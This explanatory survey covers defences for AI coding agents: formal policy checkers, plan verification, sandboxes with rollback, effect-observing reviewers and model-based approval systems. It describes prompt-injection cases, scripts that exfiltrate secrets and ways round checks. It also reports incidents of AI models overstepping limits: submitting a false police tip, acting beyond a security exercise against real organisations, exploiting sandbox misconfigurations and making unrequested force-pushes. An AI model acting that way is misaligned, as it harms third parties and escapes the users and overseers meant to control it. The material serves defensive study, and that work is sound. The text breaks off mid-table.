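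AWS also warns that the history is kept per session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that can start a new session can reset its count. Dogwood rules can also use a guardrail's score, such as the estimated likelihood that a prompt contains an attack. The rule applies the score consistently, but the decision is only as reliable as the score and isn't a proof.

### LeanGuard, step by step

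The program that evaluates the rules could still contain a mistake. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address this by writing both the rules and the evaluator in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In their main example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. A tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and the agent tries to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

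LeanGuard intercepts the call and treats it as untrusted data. Ordinary code, called an adapter, takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. Text from tools never counts as evidence, so a planted note claiming the customer has already agreed has no effect.

The evaluator then applies three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the action outright. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when this formula is true:

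allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ error-free

Here p, r and f are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no forbid may hold, and the evaluation must finish without an error. The gift-card call has a permit because exchanges are an authorised class of action, but it fails the requirement that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange, and the card isn't on the account, so LeanGuard denies it. The agent can then ask the customer and submit a corrected call.

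The last term deals with missing data. Suppose a rule allows the cancellation of an order that has not shipped, but the shipping status is missing. A naive evaluator might default "shipped" to false and allow the cancellation. LeanGuard records an error and denies the call.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, made the opposite choice for four simple checks on an airline agent. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead, which avoids new false blocks. The checks raised one small model's task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, so this design can be a sensible way to improve an agent, but it isn't suitable for certifying actions because a crash would count as permission.

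LeanGuard also records each approved call before the tool runs. If the agent tries to repeat a one-time refund while the first is still in progress, the evaluator already has a record of the first. This avoids the problem in the three-transfer example. A customer's confirmation works only once and only for the exact action shown, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different payment.

The soundness theorem covers every policy written in the system and every context. If LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula under a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a new proof. Sankar and colleagues conclude that the agent can't cause a change that the policy denies, as long as the adapter reports the facts correctly and every call that matters passes through LeanGuard.

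### What LeanGuard's results show

Sankar and colleagues first tested five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 database-changing calls that the policy forbids. With LeanGuard they made none, which follows from the design because the same rules define a violation and block it. The effect on task success is more informative. When LeanGuard told the agent which rule had failed, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

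They also used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the prompt, and in an indirect one, it is in material the agent reads.

| Measure on DTap | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
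| Harmless tasks completed, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

Most of the large drop in success on harmless tasks came from the experiment's permissions, which let agents read the customer's records and public data but not write anything. Of 1,918 harmless cases that an agent solved without LeanGuard and failed with it, 992 failed after LeanGuard blocked the registration of a medical patient. Another 810 needed some other write, such as a booking or an email. Only 103 first ran into missing data or a call whose effect LeanGuard couldn't determine. Telecom tasks rarely needed writes, so their success rate did not fall, while the success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

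The same permissions make the protection look better than it would in normal use. In travel, finance and legal work, no direct attacks succeeded, but the agent also failed every harmless task. A realistic test would give the agent the write permissions its job requires and measure both success rates again.

LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects, and almost half were general shell commands. It can certify a refund because a refund tool has a few arguments and a known effect, but it would have to send most of a coding agent's shell work to another tier.

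### Verifying a whole plan

LeanGuard checks each call as the agent makes it, so an agent can make several permitted calls and then find that it can't finish the job. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan first. The plan is a small program in a restricted language, with steps, branches and tool calls. The Dafny verifier checks it before the agent uses any tool.

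Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. The airline allows this within 24 hours of booking, and only after a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The agent writes a plan that looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago. Dafny finds that the plan can cancel the flight without checking for past flights, so Soteria rejects the plan and sends it back to the agent for repair.

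The verifier tracks what must be true at each step. Each tool has a contract that states what it requires before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. At every call, the facts established so far must imply the tool's requirements. The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every complete path obeys the policy. Checking complete paths covers duties that follow an action, which a monitor can't enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it.

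Verifying a plan does not verify the actions that follow, because the agent may depart from the plan. He et al. measured this on 50 airline tasks by adding one component at a time.

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| With plan verification | 10 | 24 |
| With reusable, verified sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| With a monitor on each call | 0 | 0 |

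Verification alone made little difference to safety, and the monitor removed the remaining violations. The plan probably helped mainly by enabling the agent to finish its tasks. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. Each task cost about $0.80, up from $0.32 for the unguarded agent.

Writing the specifications took a few hours per benchmark. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some rules they had encoded wrongly and added missing ones. The final count of zero violations therefore refers to the revised rules, and a team encoding a new policy should expect similar errors in its first version.

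### What "provably safe" leaves out

Calling an action "provably safe" assumes that the specification is right, the facts the proof relies on are true, and the action passes through the check.

Proofs don't catch a mistaken or missing rule. A model that reviewed LeanGuard's sessions still flagged 6.5% of them as breaking the written policy, compared with 9.7% without LeanGuard. Some of those flags were the reviewing model's mistakes, and others concerned instructions that nobody had turned into rules, such as not handing a customer to a human agent too early. A precisely stated rule can also be wrong most of the time. In their audit, Reddy and colleagues found that one of their checks was right all 161 times it stopped a call, while another was right only 5% of the time.

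A proof can be logically valid but rely on incorrect facts. In LeanGuard's experiments, a model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes produced faulty confirmations, including one that failed to preserve the customer's payment limit. The theorem still held because it covers whether a matching confirmation exists, not whether the customer agreed to those terms. A verifier could fail in the same way in the database incident described earlier, in which an agent gave a tool the address of a live database instead of a disposable one. A rule that allows resets only on disposable databases doesn't protect live ones if the verifier relies on the agent to identify which are disposable.

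An agent can also do harm through a route the check doesn't cover. AgentCore Policy covers traffic through its gateway, so it can't block what an agent does to the same database from a shell. LeanGuard checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the user. In all 289 attacks that succeeded against it on DTap, it had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm came from the agent's text, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

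A more accurate label for a certified action would include the rule it meets, the source of the facts, and the routes the check covers. A team that stored these details with each certificate could also see which approvals to withdraw when a rule or tool changes.

### Code that comes with a proof

Cedar, LeanGuard and Soteria avoid analysing arbitrary code by working with structured calls or restricted plans. Two older systems check program code directly. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rule. The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, then checks the proof, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier. Checking a proof is usually quick, even though finding one may be very hard. The recipient rejects any program without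 a valid proof, even if the program is safe.

Linux uses a different method for eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A verifier in the kernel analyzes each program, so the supplier doesn't have to provide a proof. The verifier follows the program's possible paths and tracks what values each register could hold. It rejects the program if it can't show that every memory access is valid and that the program finishes. Developers sometimes have to rewrite harmless programs to get them accepted. The verifier is also complicated, and researchers have found bugs in it that let an attacker take over the kernel.

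A harness could make agents' scripts easier to check by limiting what the scripting language can do. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system for running scripts in a language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can reach files or services only through operations that the system provides, and the system checks each operation against Cedar rules before allowing it. This gives a program a series of separate calls to check instead of an opaque shell command, though it is less ambitious than proving the whole script safe in advance.

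The obstacle to wider use of proof-carrying code was the work of writing proofs, which AI is now greatly reducing. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof and the model then has to try again. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years. Anthropic also reports that a team of agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks.

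This tier should grow as proofs become easier to produce, mostly because its components will be more trustworthy. A team could have a model prove that a tool on the read-only list never writes, or that an adapter handles every database record correctly. The team could then reuse that proof for thousands of calls, until someone changes the code. Short scripts that must follow a narrow rule are also good candidates. Running the project's tests is harder to cover with a proof, because the agent keeps editing the code and each run may involve many unverified packages.

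The gains depend on what the proofs establish. One of the October results shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. That is valuable, but a program with no memory errors can still delete the wrong file. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program compared the statement the agents had proved with the version in Lean's standard mathematics library and confirmed that it was the intended one. A company's refund policy usually has no such reference version, so someone who understands the policy still has to read the rules.

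## Running uncertain actions in containment

In the release example, the project's tests went to a sandbox because no program could certify them. Containment can limit the damage an action does, and it can also reveal what the action does before anyone decides to keep the results. Many sandboxes only limit damage. An ordinary sandbox can work as designed and still let the tests delete a source file inside the project folder.

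### Limits on files, processes and the network

Besides restricting access to files and network addresses, a sandbox can cap the memory a command uses and the number of programs it starts, so a runaway test can't freeze the machine.

Coding agents on Linux mostly rely on existing tools to limit file access. Docker and Bubblewrap build a restricted view of the disk before a command starts, and changing it means starting again. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a running program give up access but never regain it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six harnesses. Codex and Cursor turned a sandbox on by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered one as an option, and OpenCode had none.

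They also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. A boundary around the folder could have prevented that harm, but it would not have protected the files inside. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. It was often too restrictive for test suites and builds, and too permissive with the files it did expose.

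When a command fails in the sandbox, several harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 routine jobs, such as running a linter, in which the command also did hidden damage. Codex's sandbox stopped the commands, but Codex then asked the user for permission to run them outside it, with a prompt that showed the command but not the damage. Under a policy with this fallback, users have to decide whether to approve a command without knowing its effects, so the request should at least include a record of what the command tried to do in the sandbox.

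### Snapshots, rollback and commitment

To try out an action, the harness must be able to undo it. A snapshot records the state of the files at one moment, and a rollback restores that state. The policy must also specify when to commit, which permanently replaces the old state with the new one. Before the commit, the harness can easily undo a mistake.

Version control is a poor substitute for containment. Git skips files it is configured to ignore, which often include the ones holding passwords, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

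Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the real disk. It puts new versions of changed files in a separate store and only marks deleted files as absent. The agent sees a merged view in which all its changes appear to have happened. After each command, it gets a list of what changed, and it can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them, which the agent cannot do.

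Reading a file needs different treatment because, once an agent has read a password, a rollback can't undo that. By default, when a command tries to read a file in the user's home directory, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. If nobody answers in time, it denies the read. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers per task from the user with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was about the same.

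An earlier system, GoEX (2024), also let actions run first. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GoEX relied on undo mechanisms and limits on damage, and had a person check the results afterwards.

### How CAPER works

Wu and colleagues published their own system, CAPER, in October 2026. It has a second model make the decision before an action is committed. In their main example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace, the cleaning step deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the whole version history. The instructions for cleaning are in a separate file, the Makefile, so a reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

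CAPER handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access and has limits on memory and processes.
2. It runs the command and records its system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
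3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report.
4. A model reviewer reads the user's request, the session so far, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
5. If the reviewer allows it, the container keeps its new state and the agent gets the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

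The agent continues from the state the reviewer approved, so an allowed command runs only once. This avoids the risk that a second, real run does something the trial didn't.

The raw recording has a median size of 62.5 KB, most of it routine activity such as loading libraries, while the report has a median size of 0.9 KB. The report includes persistent file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of credentials, and for small text files it shows what changed. It also lists the files a process had read before it printed something or tried to connect, because the process may have been sending their contents. The report leaves out the values of detected secrets and gives the number of omitted events.

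In one recorded case, the agent ran a script whose name suggested a dependency check. The report showed that the script had read the project's password file, printed some text and repeatedly tried to reach an outside address. The reviewer blocked the script. CAPER had held back its output, so none of the printed text reached the agent.

### What observing the effects achieves

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. The first is *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which gives an agent ordinary development requests in workspaces where the obvious way of doing the job causes harm. Wu and colleagues used its 682 tasks that need only a shell. In some tasks a file contains planted instructions, in some the agent can easily make a damaging mistake, and in others the user asks for something that the workspace shows to be dangerous.

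The second benchmark is built from the YoloFS jobs with hidden damage. It has 102 dangerous tasks, in which the tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each has a safe twin with the same request, files and command. Only the tool's code differs, and it does no damage, so blocking the tool there is always a false block.

| System | SABER tasks harmed | SABER tasks completed safely | Hidden-damage tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
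| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | n/a |
| YoloFS, before user review | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | n/a |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode, whose model reviewer doesn't see a command's effects, had the lowest SABER harm rate of the six rival systems. The fairest comparison is with CAPER inside Claude Code, since both used the same agent and reviewing model. That model came from OpenAI, so the tested version of auto mode differs from the one Anthropic ships. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's automatic grader after finding that it counted some harmless commands as harmful. With the original grader, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0% and auto mode's was 16.0%, so the correction doesn't explain the gap.

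CAPER blocked 23.7% of the commands on SABER, and the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. Part of that drop came from agents that stopped or asked the user before doing harm, which counts as a good outcome on SABER. But the share of tasks that ended with neither harm nor a good outcome also rose, from about 14% to about 26%. SABER has no safe twins, so we can't tell how many of CAPER's blocks were mistakes.

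The twins let us separate the value of observing effects from that of a stricter reviewer. Without an effects report, CAPER's reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the twins. Wu and colleagues then had a model predict the effects by reading the command and the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program that the predicting model couldn't read. With observed effects, the reviewer blocked one of 102 twins and allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. That is four more tasks than with predictions, a difference too small to mean much.

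This is roughly what one would expect given the limits on program analysis. Reviewers who have to predict what an action will do are often unsure, and they block actions they are unsure about.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because a formatter that deletes a source file looks wrong whatever the user asked for. A reviewer that saw only the command and the effects report, without the user's request, did even better, with harm in 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and no twins blocked. Real requests can be harder to judge, because the user may want that same file deleted. The reviewer's quality also matters. With a weaker model, observed effects cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with them and 25.5% without.

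The reviewer's decision took a median of 3.2 seconds. The sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Review cost about $0.0135 per SABER task, or a little over a tenth of a cent per command. This brought the total to $0.019 per task, about three times as much as without approval, though the agent in these tests was a cheap model. The delay is negligible for a test suite that runs for minutes, but it would add up over a session of hundreds of tiny commands, so it makes sense to let certified actions skip this step.

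### Why undoing later left more harm

YoloFS showed the agent the same kind of file changes that CAPER showed its reviewer, yet it left harm in 35.3% of the 102 hidden-damage tasks. The difference is that YoloFS relied on the agent that had proposed the command to notice the damage and undo it afterward. Only three of the 66 tasks in which the agent undid changes at least once ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never did.

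Zhong and colleagues had seen the same weakness on a smaller scale. In their test, Claude undid the damage in 8 of the 11 jobs. In one of the other three, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder, then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

YoloFS is designed for a person to review the staged changes before they become permanent, and in all 11 jobs the real files were still intact at that point. Wu and colleagues judged the staged state without that review. The version they tested also blocked nothing, so it didn't prompt the user about sensitive reads. The 35.3% therefore measures how well an agent corrects itself, and the complete system should do better if the user reads the changes carefully.

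On SABER, runs with YoloFS ended with slightly more harm than runs with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent, but their own breakdown by type of harm supports this explanation only in part. Harm from outbound connections was higher with YoloFS (19.2%, against 9.6% without approval), but information leaks were slightly lower, and destruction of files was much higher (27.7% against 14.9%). A rollback can restore files, so much of the problem must be that the agent didn't use it. The overall difference could also be due to chance, and the two sets of runs used different harnesses.

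### What a rollback can't restore

A rollback restores the files in the container, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment, or restore a row deleted from a database on another machine. If a secret leaks, the owner has to replace it. A sandbox must prevent these effects, so CAPER can offer a clean rollback only because it turns the network off.

The recording also covers only one run. A tool that depends on the date, on chance or on its surroundings may behave differently next time. An attacker's code can check whether it is in a sandbox and wait, which is a well-known malware technique. CAPER avoids this problem for the command itself by committing the run it observed, but the code stays in the project. A test helper that does no harm in the sandbox may later run on a server with network access and real passwords.

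Harm can also build up over several steps. One command might add a small script and the next might change a setting so that the script runs at startup, and each change could look reasonable by itself. CAPER's reviewer sees the session history and is told to look for delayed effects, but neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the reviewer. CAPER deletes each snapshot once it allows the command, while YoloFS keeps all of its snapshots. If damage done at step 5 becomes clear only at step 12, CAPER may no longer have a snapshot from before the damage. The two designs could be combined, so that a reviewer judges each command and the session's changes reach the real project only after a final review.

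Another gap is that CAPER reviews only shell commands. It leaves file edits to the harness, because the change is visible in the edit itself. If an edit adds harmful code, CAPER can observe the effects when a later command runs it. But CAPER never tests edits that do harm directly, such as overwriting a settings file that a live service reads.

### What happens when the network is open

In October 2026, Anthropic described several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that its owners had put behind a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

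One form was on a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. This kept the damage small, but the filter belonged to the recipient, and no builder should count on a recipient having one. A rollback by Anthropic would have restored the test environment but would not have withdrawn the tip.

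An agent can cause more serious effects when its task is to break into something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This rate is a bad guide to ordinary coding, because the task involved hacking and the model's usual safeguards against hacking had been removed. But the incident does show that giving an agent a simulated network to attack doesn't confine it to that network.

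The institute no longer enables internet access by default for such tests. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

A network that is meant to be closed can be left open by mistake, as happened in the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to work out afterwards which runs had been online. The first search missed one of the four break-ins. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed further review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a separate check of recent evaluations run in the company's own sandbox software. The check found that no model had broken through the sandbox boundary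 to reach forbidden outside resources, but that models had used various configuration mistakes.

Configuration therefore deserves at least as much attention as the choice of sandbox software. As a simple precaution, the harness can try an outside connection from inside the sandbox before each session, and stop the session from starting if the connection succeeds. Anthropic has also added a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during the session. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

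### Choosing a network rule

Turning the network off is the safest choice and the simplest to test. Codex, CAPER and SABER's own sandbox all do this by default. However, any command that needs a download will fail, and a failed run shows little about what the command would have done with a connection. Teams can avoid some of these failures by installing packages before the session starts.

Claude Code's sandbox allows connections to a list of approved addresses, so downloads still work. Wu and colleagues point out that downloaded packages land in the container, so a rollback removes them. But an address that serves downloads may also accept uploads. The malicious package in the September incidents was uploaded to the main Python repository, which most Python teams would readily approve. A read-only copy of the repository would provide the packages without accepting uploads.

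The third choice is a recording proxy, a program that receives all outgoing requests, logs them and returns placeholder answers. The reviewer can read what the command tried to send, and nothing leaves the machine. Wu and colleagues suggest this for real deployments. It works well for a command that only reports usage figures, but a command that needs a true answer will carry on with invented data. A reviewer should probably not commit the results of such a run, and the report should mark the answers as simulated, as CAPER's does.

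For a coding agent, I would turn the network off for tests, install packages from a read-only copy, and route scripts through a proxy when someone wants to inspect their requests.

### The release in containment

| Action | What containment can do | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the configuration file | Hold the contents back until a check for secrets | Nothing can make the agent forget a secret it has read |
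| Edit source code | Stage the edit and restore the old text if necessary | Whether the new code is right |
| Run the project's tests | Run them from a snapshot with the network off | Tests that need an outside service |
| Push a branch | Prepare the commit locally | The push itself |
| Migrate the live database | Rehearse on a copy | The change to the live data |

Tests are the best fit for containment. If they need a database, the harness can start a disposable one inside the container and set its address itself instead of taking one from the agent.

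Containment can undo a database migration only if the database is inside the container. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the user asked for a migration, but the agent's command also dropped three tables. The effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. CAPER could undo the first attempt because the database was a file in the container. The web service's customer database is on another machine, so the harness would have to test the migration on a copy, preferably one with the personal details removed. It can then report which tables changed and how many rows each one lost, and the developer can read that before approving the real migration.

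## Putting a model reviewer between the sandbox and the person

Pushing a branch, downloading a package and migrating a live database need access beyond the sandbox. Coding agents used to stop and ask the user before taking such actions, unless the user had turned the prompts off. Between March and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Amazon each released a model reviewer that answers most of these requests in the user's place.

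One reason for adding a model reviewer was the number of approval requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that 720 of 10,000 actions in a snapshot from OpenAI's coding agent Codex would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that Amazon's coding tool used to ask before 15.8% of tool calls in command-line sessions. Users approved 97.1% of those requests, and 13.4% of sessions started with the prompts switched off. Other people kept the prompts but wrote very broad allow rules. At OpenAI, a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything to run outside the sandbox.

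The other reason is that fixed rules can't settle many of these requests, because the answer depends on what the user asked for. For example, force-pushing a branch overwrites its history on the server, which is fine if the user asked for it but destructive if the agent does it to tidy up. A rule language such as Cedar can check the branch's name, but not whether "clean up the PR" includes a force-push. A language model can read the conversation and judge, though it will sometimes be wrong.

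### How auto mode chooses a route

Claude Code's auto mode sends an action to its reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, only if neither of two less compute-intensive checks has already allowed it.

The harness starts with the user's own allow rules and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches. When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including those that allow "python". Narrow rules stay in force, so if the user has chosen to always allow the project's test command, that command still skips the review. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can let a destructive command argument through, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier regardless of allow rules.

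Next, the harness lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this exemption no longer covers protected paths, including Git's internal folder, the scripts a shell runs at startup and most of Claude Code's own configuration. A change to one of these can cause a command to run later or loosen the agent's permissions, so the classifier reviews it.

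Everything else also goes to the classifier, including other shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier is prompted to judge an action by its real effect instead of its wording. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. Under the prompt, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't authorise a fix.

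### Why the second stage misses more

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

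| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It can also add misses by approving overeager actions that the first stage was right to flag. These figures imply that it approved about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. False blocks fell from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions.

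Reasoning about every action would catch at least as many bad actions as the two stages do together, because the fast filter can only let extra ones through. The filter saves time and money. Most actions pass it and skip the reasoning stage, and for the rest the system can reuse nearly all the work it did to read the prompt the first time.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. The figures date from March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, with more rules and more information, so today's rates are probably different.

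In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

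### What the reviewer reads

The harness removes the agent's messages and tool output from a session before the classifier reads it, leaving mostly the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent's messages could mislead the classifier, because an agent trying to delete something may claim that the user implicitly approved the deletion or that the target belongs to the agent. Tool output is where an attacker's planted instructions usually arrive. If a web page contains instructions to send the project's passwords to some address, the classifier never reads the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the upload.

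Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The agent still reads the planted text, so a separate check scans tool output and attaches a warning when something looks like an attack. To succeed, an attacker has to get past this check, mislead the agent, and get it to propose an action that looks consistent with the user's request.

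Because the classifier doesn't receive tool output, it can't check where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the ID could come from a query or the agent could have made it up. Similarly, if a forced delete uses a variable for the folder name, the variable's value may appear only in earlier output. Auto mode now blocks such a delete until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder.

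Some of the missing facts now come from the harness. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks the repository's status itself and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted repository. These checks are more reliable than the agent's account. The separation isn't complete, though, because the classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent and may have come with a repository that somebody else wrote.

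Delegation creates another gap because the first agent's instructions to the second take the place of the user's messages, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the delegated task before the handover, while the original request is still visible. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case something that agent read had hijacked it.

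### How OpenAI, Cursor and Kiro differ

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, depends more heavily on the sandbox. Codex runs whatever it can inside the sandbox, and Auto-review checks only requests to go outside it. Of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

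Auto-review also receives more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically gets tool output and the updates the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. This may let it tell where a job number came from, but planted text and the agent's own arguments can also reach it. Anthropic's comparison favours leaving that material out, but it covers only one classifier and one kind of mistake.

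In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That rate rose to 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer rated most of the additional misses too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed. The 9.7% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 17%, because the 17% comes from real sessions.

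Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests a false-block rate of about 0.9% among requests to leave the sandbox, if the users were right to approve them. Approvals from people who approve nearly everything are weak evidence that the requests should have been approved.

Cursor's reviewer can search the workspace and read files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the example of a command that runs a Python script, whose safety depends on what the script contains. Reading the script is better than guessing from its filename, but it fails when the program is compiled or its behaviour depends on data that the reviewer doesn't look at. CAPER avoids that weakness because its reviewer sees what the command did.

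Because the review delays every action it covers, Cursor wanted a small, fast model. The models that reasoned least were not always the quickest, since one that had trouble interpreting the policy could take longer to reach a worse answer. To test the reviewer, the team labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of internal work and added synthetic cases of serious harm. They also ran the same case repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed it six times and blocked it four times, they took the policy to be unclear and rewrote it. Repeated runs take little effort and can reveal a problem in any model reviewer, even when nobody knows the right answer.

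Auto mode and Auto-review return either "allow" or "block". Kiro's reviewer, which Amazon introduced in November 2026, can also ask the user when it is unsure. In a week of internal use, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the rest. It settled about 97% of those without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The median review took less than a second.

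| System | Share of actions reviewed | Reviewed actions blocked | Interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
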